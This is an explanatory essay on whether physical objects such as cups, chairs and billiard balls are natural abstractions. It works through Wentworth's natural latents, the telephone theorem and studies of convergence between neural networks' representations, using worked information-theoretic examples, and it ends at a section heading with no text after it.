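# Arguments that physical objects are natural abstractions

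## The claim that objects are natural abstractions

People who look at a table holding a cup, a tennis ball and a paperback see separate objects, and many animals and machine-vision systems apparently do too. But a list of the particles in the scene doesn't determine that division. The same matter could be grouped in other ways, such as half the cup with a corner of the table, or the ball with the last forty pages of the book. Even if the scene is cut into only ten chunks, there are 115,975 ways to sort them into groups. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, the host Daniel Filan raised an even odder candidate of the kind philosophers discuss, a single object made of a random bit of Jupiter, a random bit of Mars and a random bit of Wentworth's hat. Both men agreed that it was a bad candidate, but it is hard to explain why.

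A grouping is any such division of a scene into candidate objects. One view is that the world itself largely determines which groupings are good. The best-known form of this view is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth set out as a research project in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that many different learners would come to use because of how the world is structured. Wentworth became interested in the question through his work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He reasons that people care about trees, cars and other people rather than arrangements of particles, so it matters whether a machine's concepts match theirs. Applied to the table, the hypothesis is that "cup" is such a summary and "half the cup plus a corner of the table" is not. The opposing view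 is that the cup's boundary depends on who is looking, with what equipment and for what purpose.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

Wentworth split the hypothesis into three claims, and people on both sides of the argument often run them together:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system holds the information that matters far away from it.
- Human-compatibility: those summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language, ordinary objects among them.
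- Convergence: a wide variety of learners arrive at roughly the same summaries.

Any one of these claims could be true while another is false. For example, there might be many good summaries of the world that people mostly miss, or people and machines might agree on summaries more because of their shared training than because of how the world is.

Abstractability is the easiest to support. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is the only number one needs from it to predict what the gearbox does. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth described his water bottle, which contains something like a mole of particles (6 × 10²³), with about six numbers for its position and orientation and a few more for the lid. The evidence comes from physics, since one can simulate a system in fine detail and measure how much of what happens in one region affects a distant one. A reader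 commenting on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* raised a problem with the word "small". Extra numbers nearly always make a description slightly more accurate (the gas law describes a box of air well, and tracking the air currents too would describe it slightly better), and there may be no sharp point at which the gains stop. If there isn't, good summaries exist, but the world doesn't determine how detailed they should be.

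Wentworth wanted to test human-compatibility by computing the good summaries of a simulated world without any human labels and checking whether they included recognisable things. He hoped eventually for an "abstraction thermometer" that would do the same for the real world. Meanwhile, he relies on evidence from how children learn words. A child picks up "apple" from one or two examples. A one-megabyte image has about eight million bits, so there are about 2^8,000,000 possible images. A rule for sorting them into apples and non-apples could classify each one either way, so finding the right rule by brute force would take about that many labelled images. Children must therefore start with a short list of things that a word might stand for. This seems right, but the list could come from the world or from the kind of brain that children share with their parents. Wentworth also allows that some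 human concepts don't follow the natural boundaries, and he expects people who use words for those concepts to keep confusing one another. Human-compatibility is therefore a claim about most concepts, and a single exception wouldn't refute it.

Minds can converge on natural abstractions without every mind using all of them. As Wentworth noted in the same comments, islanders near the equator may never encounter snow and never form the concept. He claims that the set of natural abstractions is roughly discrete, so two people who both have a notion of snow won't have notions that differ by an arbitrarily small amount. A commenter there proposed separating a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a stronger "unique abstraction hypothesis". The distinction also applies to objects, since a cup could be a useful unit without being the unit that every capable learner reaches.

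The direct test is to train different kinds of learner on a simulated world whose good summaries the experimenter already knows, then look for those summaries inside each learner. In a reply to Alfred Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Wentworth said it would count against his view if capable, general-purpose systems in the same environment failed to converge because they had different goals or constraints.

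So far the evidence comes mostly from comparisons of existing neural networks. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks grow more alike internally as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the usual similarity scores rise with a network's size even when there is no real similarity. Wider networks score higher by chance, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers to search for the best match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network to measure what chance alone would produce. After they corrected the scores for this, the trend towards a common overall geometry largely disappeared, but which items are close neighbours was still similar across networks.

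Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, then showed that the correction can itself remove a trend. On the LLaMA-1 language models, it changed the relation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict this drop from features of individual models alone. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the trend kept its sign. They conclude that the question of global convergence is open.

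This evidence about objects is rather indirect, because the scores compare how two networks arrange whole images or captions relative to one another. Two networks could both represent two photographs of a cup as similar without either representing the cup as a unit separate from the table.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) questions how much agreement between similar learners can show, since learners under similar pressures may agree for reasons that lie partly in the learners. It compares them to sharks and dolphins, which have similar bodies because both had to move fast through water. Their shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like them. The post's main example is an image classifier that labels apples much as people do, but labels an apple "toaster" with high confidence after someone makes a tiny change to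 the pixels. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same picture, and the changes that fooled those classifiers made sense to people. When a cloud was altered to be classified as a mountain, for example, the image gained a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow. The human-like concept therefore depended on the design of the network as well as on the pictures. The post still expects solid bodies to be among the most widely shared abstractions, because a handful of variables can replace something like 10²⁵ of them.

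### Same predictions, different insides

Two learners could agree perfectly about what will happen next and still divide the table and cup into different objects. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in the 1970s that two theories can fit all the same observations and still differ in what they contain, and *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from this problem. Suppose one program stores a position for the cup and a position for the table. Another stores a position for "half the cup plus a corner of the table", a correction for how far the half-cup has moved from the corner, and a rule that makes the other half of the cup follow. With enough such corrections, the two programs predict exactly the same images. Wentworth gave a more extreme case in the AXRP interview, where he said a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out, and behave optimally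 even though everything in between looks like noise.

A defender of natural abstractions therefore needs a condition beyond accurate prediction that picks out the cup. Wentworth and Lorell propose one based on a few ideas from probability and information theory.

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a quantity. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The entropy of a quantity X is H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), summed over its possible values x. If the cup is equally likely to stand in any of the table's four corners, its position has an entropy of 2 bits.

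Mutual information measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. If we learn that the cup is on the left side of the table, two possible corners remain, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the side and the corner share 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The position of an unbroken cup's left half determines which corner the right half is in, so the two positions share all 2 bits. The position of a ball placed without regard to the cup shares no information with the cup's position.

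A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that explains what they do observe. Suppose a lamp outside the picture lights the table. For someone who has only the picture, whether the lamp is on is a latent that explains why the cup and the ball are both bright or both dim. The two brightnesses are conditionally independent given the state of the lamp. A viewer can take a bright cup as a sign that the ball is bright too, but learns nothing about the ball from the cup after finding out whether the lamp is on. In symbols, P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ), where x₁ and x₂ are the two brightnesses and λ is the state of the lamp.

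Mediation is this condition applied to all the parts of a system, so that they are independent once the latent is known. Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a die of unknown bias. Someone who sees sixty sixes in a hundred rolls should expect more sixes. But someone who already knew the exact bias would learn nothing from those rolls about the next one, because the rolls are related only through the bias.

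Redundancy is the condition that one can work out the latent Λ from any single part. Their example is a photograph of a bike, cut into small patches, with the bike's colour as the latent. One can read the colour off any patch that shows painted frame, though not off a patch of tyre. Formally, for each part Xᵢ there is a function fᵢ with Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ). The approximate version allows a little uncertainty about the latent, with H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every part.

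A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy, exactly or approximately, is a natural latent. Neither example qualifies yet. Knowing that the bike is red doesn't make the patches independent, because a tube that runs off the edge of one patch continues into the next. A single roll gives very little information about a die's bias, but the die becomes a good example if one takes 1,000 rolls and treats the first 500 as one part and the last 500 as another. The two halves give nearly the same estimate of the bias, and they are still independent given the bias.

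Wentworth and Lorell calculated how close a variable comes to being redundant in a related case, a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. Before any flips, the majority result of the first batch has an entropy of 1 bit. For someone who has seen only the second batch, 0.058 bits remain on average. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, for which the majority is close to a toss-up. Such coins make up about 6 percent of the range, and 6 percent of one bit is close to the computed figure. The majority result is thus very close to redundant, but it isn't a mediator. Coins that land heads 60 percent and 95 percent of the time both produce a majority of heads, so the exact count in one batch still helps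 to predict the count in the other.

The die also shows a limit of the approach, which is that whether a natural latent exists depends on what one takes the parts to be. Wentworth and Lorell assume that two agents already agree on how to split their observations into parts and make the same predictions about them, and that each agent's latents satisfy mediation. Under these assumptions, they prove that if one agent's latent is natural, the other agent's latents always determine it, which is an answer to Quine. But for the table, the original question was how to split things up. A defender can start from small patches of space, which can be specified without presupposing cups, but then has to show that the cup emerges from them.

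### The case for the cup and the case against

Three arguments suggest that a physical object, such as a cup, is a natural abstraction. First, its parts share information. One can work out where the rim and base are from the position and tilt of the handle, so the position and orientation of the whole cup are a candidate natural latent. Second, the parts move together, so pushing the handle moves the whole cup but not the table. Third, the cup interacts with its surroundings in only a few ways. If a ball rolls into the cup, the ball's motion depends on the cup's position and weight, and hardly at all on the jostling of the cup's molecules.

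The objections put more weight on the observer. The first concerns purpose. A waiter clearing the table may treat a cup and saucer as one load, while a potter repairing the cup is interested in the handle. Harwood argues that differences in goals are enough to give otherwise identical systems different abstractions. The second objection concerns scale. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that human models of the world centre on things of roughly a metre, a second and a kilogram. A learner the size of a molecule might have no use for the concept of a cup. The third concerns sensors. *An Ontology of Representations* contends that current AI systems are converging on the human-scale world as captured by human instruments and theories. An animal that relied on smell might divide the same table according to where the coffee vapour drifts.

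## A wooden chair: parts that share information

The argument from shared information is easy to check on a wooden chair, because a chair has many parts that can be sawn off. Suppose a visitor who knows the chair's shape sees only its backrest through a half-open door. The visitor can work out where the seat and all four legs are. Six numbers describe a rigid body's position and orientation, three for each. Either the backrest or the seat is enough to determine all six, so the parts carry redundant information.

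Mediation holds if someone who knows the six numbers for the chair's position and orientation can't predict the left front leg any better by also looking at the backrest. Only small vibrations are left to predict, and in a simple model of the chair, the vibrations of different parts are independent. The six numbers are then a natural latent, as Wentworth and Lorell define it, over the positions and orientations of the chair's parts at one moment.

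A chair's position and orientation do not account for all the information its parts share. If someone hits the seat with a hammer, the vibrations in the four legs are related. If the chair has stood in the sun, one warm leg is a sign that the others are warm. A defender can treat sound and temperature as background that the observer already knows, and ask whether position and orientation account for the remaining shared information. Probability theory allows this, but the answer then depends partly on what the defender counts as background.

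Another natural latent, this one over time, is the chair's geometry, meaning the shapes of its pieces and the distances between them. Take the parts to be the whole chair on Monday and the whole chair on Friday, and suppose people have dragged it around so much in between that its position on Monday doesn't help predict its position on Friday. The geometry is still the same, so one can measure it on either day, and the chair's states on the two days share no other information. In the general pattern Wentworth and Lorell describe, some systems, over a long enough time, keep one component of their state almost unchanged and thoroughly scramble the rest. The unchanged component is then an approximate natural latent between the early state and the late one. If nobody moves the chair all week, its position is part of the unchanged component too.

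On this account, a chair is one thing to the extent that it has both latents: a lasting geometry and a position that all of its parts reveal at any given time.

The parts can't be too small. A dot of paint on the seat shows where that dot is, but the chair could be turned any way around it, so the dot fixes three of the six numbers but not the three for orientation. A larger piece has its own orientation, though it may be hard to measure well. Suppose we can locate each end of a piece to within about 1 mm. We then know the direction of a 20 mm splinter to within about 4 degrees, which is an error of 35 mm at the other end of the chair, half a metre away. For a 200 mm piece, the error there is 3.5 mm.

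One could also weaken redundancy to require only that the latent can still be worked out when any one part is missing. Dots of paint easily meet this condition. But Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds get worse as the number of parts grows, so they recommend grouping small parts into a few large ones, as with the two batches of die rolls.

### Any mediator determines any redundant latent

A theorem that Wentworth and Lorell proved in 2025 turns this description of a chair into an argument about what different learners will have in common. Suppose Λ is a mediator between two parts, X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is a redundant latent, meaning that one can compute Λ′ from either part alone. Then Λ determines Λ′.

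One can think of the mediator as the only pipe between the two parts. The redundant latent turns up at both ends, so it must have gone through the pipe, and anyone who can see everything in the pipe can read it off. For the exact case there is a short proof. Since Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂),

H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(f₁(X₁); f₂(X₂) | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0.

The first step holds because a quantity shares all of its entropy with itself. The inequality holds because calculating something from one part can't create new information about the other, and the last expression is zero by the mediation condition. If mediation has an error of ε_med bits and redundancy an error of ε_red bits, the remaining uncertainty about Λ′ is at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits. In Carol's coin-flipping example, the coin's bias therefore determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

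A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so it can take either role in the theorem. Every other mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. For example, the chair's six numbers plus the name of whoever last moved it also make the parts independent, and this larger set includes the six numbers. The natural latent also determines every other redundant latent, which makes it the largest of those. For example, one can tell which half of the room the chair is in from any large part of it (unless the chair straddles the middle), and one can also tell from the six numbers. If two learners each find a natural latent over the same parts, each latent determines the other, so both contain the same information, perhaps in different units.

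Wentworth and Lorell then ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. They assume that both latents are mediators. If Alice's latent is natural, the theorem gives her this guarantee. The converse also holds, because Bob could use a very crude latent. He could store only the backrest, which is a mediator because anyone who already knows everything about the backrest learns nothing more about the seat from looking at the backrest again. Alice's latent must therefore be computable from the backrest alone. Bob could instead store only the seat, so her latent must also be computable from the seat alone. These two requirements are the redundancy condition, so under these assumptions only natural latents have the guarantee.

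The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to split what they observe into the same parts and make the same predictions about them, though they may disagree about other things. It also requires a natural latent to exist, and often none does. For example, three flips of a coin of unknown bias have no natural latent, because one flip is far too little to reveal the bias. In the exact case, two parts have a natural latent only if the same quantity can be computed from either part alone, and the parts are independent given that quantity.

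Other assumptions might lead to a similar result. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* compares natural latents with condensation, another theory that gives conditions under which two agents' models will use the same latent variables.

Real learners never make exactly the same predictions, and learners whose predictions nearly match can still have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample in which a communication line carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the line is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each allows a chance of about 1 in 2⁵⁰ that the other is right, so about 50 bits of evidence would change either one's mind, which is very little compared with a million-bit message. Yet Alice's natural latent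 is the entire message, while Bob's is empty.

A commenter there doubted that this was a defect, since one short report can rightly change how a researcher divides up a system. This seems right for chairs. Someone who learns that a saw cut is hidden under the paint should start to think of the leg as a separate thing, and telling them takes only a few words. Still, two learners whose predictions score about equally well could have very different natural latents. The post includes a partial fix, a way of constructing the latents so that similar predictions lead to similar latents, but its bound gets looser as the number of parts increases.

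Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a system contains certain information. Wentworth's encrypting system would meet this guarantee, because an encrypted position determines the position, though nobody could calculate it in practice without the key. So would the program that stores "half the cup plus a corner of the table" and a list of corrections. One can compute the cup's position from everything in that program's memory, but the program may not have a single quantity for the cup or ever handle the cup as a unit.

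### A block that jitters by a millimetre

To see how well real parts meet the two conditions, we can replace the chair with a block that slides along a rail, so that one number P gives its position. P varies from scene to scene with a standard deviation of 100 mm. Each part also jitters independently, with a standard deviation of 1 mm. If we subtract each part's fixed offset within the block, two parts have positions X₁ = P + N₁ and X₂ = P + N₂, where N₁ and N₂ are the jitters. All the quantities are normally distributed.

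The correlation between X₁ and X₂ is ρ = 100² / (100² + 1²), or about 0.9999. The mutual information of two normally distributed quantities is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), which here is about 6.1 bits. Someone who sees one part can place the other to within about 1.4 mm instead of 100 mm. Once P is known, only the independent jitters are left, so the two parts share no information. The exact position P is therefore a perfect mediator, but it isn't perfectly redundant, because one part reveals P only to within about 1 mm.

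An obvious remedy is to round the position. If one rounds it to the nearest 10 mm, a single part usually settles the rounded value, and the only doubtful cases are those where the block is close to the edge of a 10 mm interval. On average 0.26 bits of uncertainty remain, out of the 5.4 bits that the rounded position contains. But the block can still be anywhere within its interval, and the parts agree about where, so they go on sharing 1.1 bits that the rounded position doesn't explain. Other grids give other compromises:

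| Position rounded to | Bits two parts still share (mediation error) | Bits of doubt about the rounded position after seeing one part (redundancy error) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| 5 mm | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 10 mm | 1.11 | 0.26 |
| 20 mm | 1.94 | 0.13 |
| 50 mm | 3.16 | 0.05 |

No latent gets both errors down to zero. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects this with two results from the 1970s. Gács and Körner looked for the largest quantity that two observers can each calculate with certainty from their own data. For the block, only a constant qualifies, so the answer is 0 bits, however small the jitter. Wyner looked for the smallest quantity that explains all the dependence between the two sets of data. For the block, that takes about 7.1 bits, one more than the parts share. An exact natural latent would have to be calculable from either set of data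 and also explain all the dependence between them, so it exists only when both answers equal the mutual information.

Very little noise is enough to eliminate the information that two people can both calculate with certainty. Suppose they hold copies of the same random bit, and one copy has a 1 percent chance of being replaced with a fresh coin toss. The copies still share 0.955 bits of information, but the two people can no longer both calculate any of it with certainty.

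*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) works out the compromises in between. Its measure of redundancy error is slightly different from the one in the table: the amount that a second part still adds about the latent for someone who has seen the first. With this measure, the errors obey an identity for any latent and any two parts:

I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

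The left side is the total redundancy error, and the last term is the mediation error. For the block's exact position, the right side is 7.1 − 6.1 + 0, so there is half a bit of error for each part. A block that jittered by only a micrometre would have the same error, and only a block with no jitter would have none. Half a bit is what one gains by averaging two equally good readings, which reduces the uncertainty about P from 1 mm to 0.7 mm. This error seems large for such a rigid object, but it is no reason to think that the two readings are of different blocks.

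The post also derives the best possible trade-off between the two errors for normally distributed parts. If s is the correlation that remains between the parts given the latent, the redundancy error per part is at least ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + s)). The larger of the two errors is smallest when the latent is a slightly blurred position, which leaves about 1 mm of uncertainty about where the block is. Both errors are then about 0.21 bits.

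These errors are small compared with the 6.1 bits, nearly all of which the best compromise explains, and they get relatively smaller with larger parts. If each part is the average of a hundred jittering pieces, its own jitter is only 0.1 mm. Two such parts share about 9.5 bits, but the errors of the best compromise are still 0.21 bits. So for a rigid body, position is a natural latent to a good approximation.

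A blurred position contains some randomness, so two observers of the same block might write down different values. A latent calculated directly from the parts would be neater. In 2025 *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof that whenever a good noisy latent exists, a comparably good one without added noise also exists, but one step was invalid. A year later *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* gave a computer-checked proof for two parts. The total error of the noiseless latent is at most a fixed multiple of the total error of the noisy one. The multiple was 1,771 at first, and contributors have since reduced it to 96 and shown that it can't go below about 1.95.

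For the block, the blurred position has a total error of about 0.62 bits. Averaging the two parts' positions and rounding to the nearest 5 mm gives a total of about 1.25 bits. The general theorem only rules out totals above 60 bits, and the parts share just 6.1 bits, so we have to calculate the error directly for an object like this.

### Sawing off a leg

Suppose someone saws off a leg and lets it slide along the rail independently of the rest of the chair, with the same 100 mm spread. Two parts of the remaining chair still share 6.1 bits of information, but a piece of the leg shares none with a piece of the seat. An observer who sees only the leg has the full 5.4 bits of uncertainty about the seat's position, rounded to 10 mm. Before the sawing, seeing a piece of the leg would have left 0.26 bits.

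The seat and the leg each have a natural latent, but the two together have none. As a latent, the pair of their positions would make all the parts independent, but no single part reveals both positions. The only thing one could calculate both from the leg alone and from the seat alone is a constant, because the two are independent, and a constant doesn't explain why the parts of the seat share information. A defender of natural abstractions would want this result, and it didn't require anyone to label the leg as a separate object.

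The change is gradual, though. Suppose the leg is still attached by a loose joint that lets it shift by about 10 mm. A piece of the leg and a piece of the seat then share 3.3 bits, roughly half as much as two pieces of a sound chair. Pieces of the leg also share 2.8 bits with one another that the seat's position doesn't explain, since they all shift together. If the leg has come off but is lying within about 100 mm of the chair, it still shares half a bit with the seat because both are in the same area. The mathematics gives an amount of shared information in each case, but no threshold below which the leg stops being part of the chair.

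### Half a chair passes too

The front half of the chair passes every test that the whole chair passes. Each part of the front half reveals that half's position and orientation, and the parts are independent given those six numbers. The same is true of the chair without its left arm, and of a set of a thousand splinters scattered through the frame.

The theorem gives no basis for choosing between the front half and the whole chair, because their latents contain the same information. Someone who knows the geometry can calculate either latent from the other. The conditions therefore identify a position and orientation but don't determine how much of the wood they belong to. This is a serious gap in an argument about objects, since people who disagree about objects usually disagree about where one ends and the next begins.

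The natural fix is to take the largest set of parts that meets both conditions. We can find it by starting with any piece of the seat and adding pieces as long as both conditions still hold. Adding the other half of the chair doesn't raise the errors, so the final set is never just half a chair. A sawn-off leg is excluded because adding it raises the redundancy error from 0.26 bits to 5.4. Equivalently, two groups should merge when each one's natural latent determines the other's. Stated this way, the rule isn't entirely arbitrary, because a model that stored the positions of the front and back halves separately would store the same six numbers twice.

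But the rule needs a tolerance, and the tolerance can decide the outcome. A piece of the loose leg leaves about 2.1 bits of uncertainty about the seat's position rounded to 10 mm, so someone who allows an error of half a bit should exclude the leg. Rounding to 100 mm instead reduces the uncertainty to 0.26 bits, so the leg should be included, but it also leaves much more of the information that the parts share unexplained. Nothing in the chair itself determines which of these errors matters more.

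There may also be more than one largest set. In a long bicycle chain, you can predict the positions of a link's neighbours quite precisely from its own position, but a link at one end is a poor guide to the other end. At any given tolerance, starting from different links can give different, overlapping stretches of chain, with no reason to call one of them the object rather than another.

The largest set can also be too large. If the chair is bolted to the deck of a ship, every part of the ship reveals where the chair is, so the rule picks out the whole ship. A defender could accept this and argue that the chair has become part of the ship, but passengers will still regard it as a chair.

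### Choosing the parts first

An opponent can reasonably object that the argument assumes its conclusion by starting from "the chair's parts", because someone had to know which parts of the scene belonged to the chair before testing whether they shared a latent.

One reply is that every clustering problem is circular in this way, and clustering works anyway. Deciding which points belong to a cluster requires knowing where the cluster is, which in turn depends on which points belong to it. The usual method is to start with a guess, then alternate between assigning points to clusters and locating the clusters until nothing changes.

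Suppose a camera follows six specks, four on a chair and two on a ball. Between two frames the chair moves 100 mm to the right and the ball moves 40 mm to the left. We start with a bad guess, in which group A has three chair specks and one ball speck, and group B has one of each. The average movement is 65 mm to the right in A and 30 mm to the right in B. We then move each speck to the group whose average is closer to its own movement, which puts all four chair specks in A and both ball specks in B. The averages become 100 mm to the right and 40 mm to the left, and further rounds change nothing, so we have separated the chair's specks from the ball's without anyone specifying which were which.

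This answers the charge of circularity, at least for simple cases, but it doesn't show that there is only one answer. If each group starts with two chair specks and one ball speck, both averages are 53 mm and the procedure moves nothing. Defenders expect that different starting points will usually lead to the same few groupings, which fits Wentworth's claim that the set of natural abstractions is roughly discrete. That has to be tested, and the result could be different for a cluttered kitchen than for six specks. We also have to tell the procedure how many groups to look for. If we choose three, it may split the chair in two, and we would again need the merging rule and its tolerance.

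The objection also has a deeper form that clustering doesn't answer. Clustering sorts specks into groups only after somebody has decided that the scene consists of specks. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* (2024) has the same limitation. It presents a way to calculate a natural latent without guessing it in advance, by redrawing every variable at random given all the others, but the method still needs a list of variables to start with.

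A different list of variables can make the latent disappear. If we record the average of the block's two jittering parts, M = (X₁ + X₂)/2, and their difference, D = X₁ − X₂, instead of X₁ and X₂, we lose no information, because we can calculate either pair from the other. But M and D are independent, so the 6.1 bits of shared information are gone, along with the reason for thinking that the block's position is special. Physicists often describe two bodies by their centre of mass and their separation, so this description isn't contrived.

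The defender answers that physics gives a reason to prefer one kind of list, in which each variable describes a small patch of space at one time. Influences spread from each place to neighbouring places, eyes and cameras receive light from particular directions, and a hand pushes on a particular spot. The average M combines information from two separate places, and no learner receives it directly. How a learner encodes the contents of a single patch doesn't matter, because mutual information stays the same if one relabels the values of X₁ without involving X₂.

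This reply seems right about M and D, and it gives very different learners a common starting point. It is better understood as a claim about the order in which learners get information than as a ban on combining information from distant places, since such a ban would rule out the physicist's concept of centre of mass. The claim applies to any learner whose sensors are in particular places.

But a fixed patch of space isn't a part of the chair, because it may contain a bit of chair leg in one scene and air in the next. In the block example, "the left end" meant a piece of wood that moves with the block. A chair has perhaps 0.01 cubic metres of wood and the room might have 50 cubic metres of space, so if the chair could be anywhere, a given small patch holds wood about one time in 5,000. Learning whether it does gives, on average, less than 0.003 bits of information about where the chair is.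 Redundancy therefore fails almost completely over small patches of space, and the chair's natural latent appears only after the learner starts to follow bits of wood from patch to patch.

A learner can do this without having the concept of a chair. It only has to match each speck with a similar speck nearby in the next frame, then apply the clustering procedure. So the defender can derive a chair from patches of space without assuming the chair, but only for learners that track matter over time, and only after settling how large the errors may be.

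## Billiard balls and a pencil: limited interaction with the surroundings

Shared information couldn't explain why a whole chair is an object and its front half isn't. The argument from limited interaction is based instead on how little of an object's internal detail affects its surroundings. A billiard ball contains about 10²⁵ atoms, but a player needs only about a dozen numbers to predict where it will send a second ball. If all the ball's interactions with its surroundings depend on the same dozen numbers, very different learners have a reason to keep track of them.

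### Counting the numbers in a collision

Listing the position and velocity of every atom in a billiard ball would take six numbers per atom, or nearly 10²⁶ in total. To predict a collision with another ball, eleven numbers per ball are enough: three each for the position of the centre, the velocity and the spin, one for the mass and one for the radius. Orientation isn't needed because an evenly made sphere behaves the same whichever way it is turned. Two more numbers describe the pair, one for how well the balls bounce off each other and one for how much their surfaces grip.

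Take two pool balls, each 57 mm across with a mass of 170 g. Ball A moves at 2 m/s towards ball B, which is at rest, along a line that passes 28.5 mm to one side of B's centre. When they touch, the line between their centres makes an angle of 30 degrees with A's path, since the sine of that angle is 28.5/57. Without friction, the balls can push on each other only along this line. If they also lose no energy, B takes over the part of A's velocity that points along the line, 2 × cos 30° = 1.73 m/s, and A keeps the other part, 2 × sin 30° = 1 m/s. In general, B leaves with velocity

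v_B = (1 + e) · m_A / (m_A + m_B) · (v_A · n) n,

where n is an arrow of length 1 from A's centre to B's, and e is 1 for a perfect bounce and 0 for none. A's mass and velocity appear directly, and its position and radius come in through n. Spin matters through friction. If the friction coefficient is 0.05, the sideways push is at most 5 percent of the main one, so A's spin can turn B's path by up to about 3 degrees. The heat motion of A's atoms, by contrast, changes the velocity of the whole ball by only about 10⁻¹⁰ m/s.

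The eleven numbers may need many decimal places. If A's path is 1 mm further to the side, B leaves at an angle 1.2 degrees wider and is 20 mm off course after a metre. Each further collision like this multiplies the error by about 20, so an error the size of an atom exceeds the width of a ball after seven collisions. Heninger (2023) found that errors grow more slowly in pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position increases about fivefold with each bounce and goes from the size of an atom to the size of the table's disks in 12 bounces. A's few numbers therefore determine what B does next, and probably what a third ball does, but the outcome of a long chain of collisions depends on details that nobody could measure.

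### Information at a distance

Wentworth extends the argument from collisions to influences of every kind. He treats an abstraction of X, some part of the world, as a summary f(X) that keeps the information that is relevant far away, so that P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for any Y far from X. His talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* gives billiards, electronics and a pencil as physical examples. Someone across the room who is deciding whether to fetch a pencil may care about its position and length, but not about how the graphite crystals are arranged.

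He expects such summaries to be small because physical influences are local, so the ball can affect distant things only through whatever lies between. We can picture a series of nested shells around the ball. What happens outside a shell depends on what happens inside only through the shell. A set of variables that separates two regions in this way is called a Markov blanket. The shells can also follow one another in time, since the state of the whole table at one instant separates its past from its future.

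Information then passes from shell to shell like a whispered message in the game of Telephone, and over a long enough distance even a small constant error rate erases it. Suppose people pass a yes-or-no message down a line and each of them gets it wrong 1 percent of the time. The listener has 0.92 bits of information about the original after one handover, 0.56 bits after ten, and 0.013 bits after a hundred. If everyone passes the message on perfectly, the full bit survives however long the line is.

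The telephone theorem, from Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), makes this precise. Let M₀ be the state of the ball and M₁, M₂, … the states of successive shells. The theorem assumes that these form a Markov chain, meaning that each shell depends on the earlier states only through the one just before it, and that the first shell contains a finite amount of information about the ball. The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) can't increase from one shell to the next, because passing a message on can't add information about its source. It also can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit, and the loss at each step shrinks towards zero.

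*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* works out when a step loses nothing at all, for variables with finitely many possible values. I(M₀; Mₙ) equals I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) exactly when there are functions fₙ and fₙ₊₁ such that

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1,

P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | fₙ(Mₙ)), and the same for n + 1.

Some quantity has the same value in both shells and contains everything that either shell reveals about the ball. This quantity can always be the probability distribution P(M₀ | Mₙ), which is what an ideal observer of shell n would believe about the ball. In one of Wentworth's examples, the shells are successive moments in a sealed box of gas. After a long time, only conserved quantities such as the energy, the number of molecules and the volume still help predict what the gas will do.

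On the billiard table, this divides the eleven numbers into two kinds. The ball's mass and radius hardly change for years, however many collisions it has, but information about its position and velocity is lost within a dozen collisions. Yet position was the chair's natural latent, and it is the first thing most people would want to know about a ball. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, raise the same difficulty with a gear, whose speed of rotation matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy. They think most interesting abstractions belong to these intermediate distances, whereas the theorem is about the limit of infinite distance.

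Wentworth himself also pointed out a loophole: information can travel any distance without a perfect copy, if there are enough imperfect ones. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first one, throws the first away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Every cut has a random error with standard deviation σ, so no string exactly matches the one it was copied from. But the errors partly cancel, so the average length changes less with each generation. In the limit, the average is as accurate as a single measurement of the original string whose error has standard deviation σ. This seems important for visible objects, because light from a pencil carries copies of much the same information to every part of a room.

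### A random network in place of a ball

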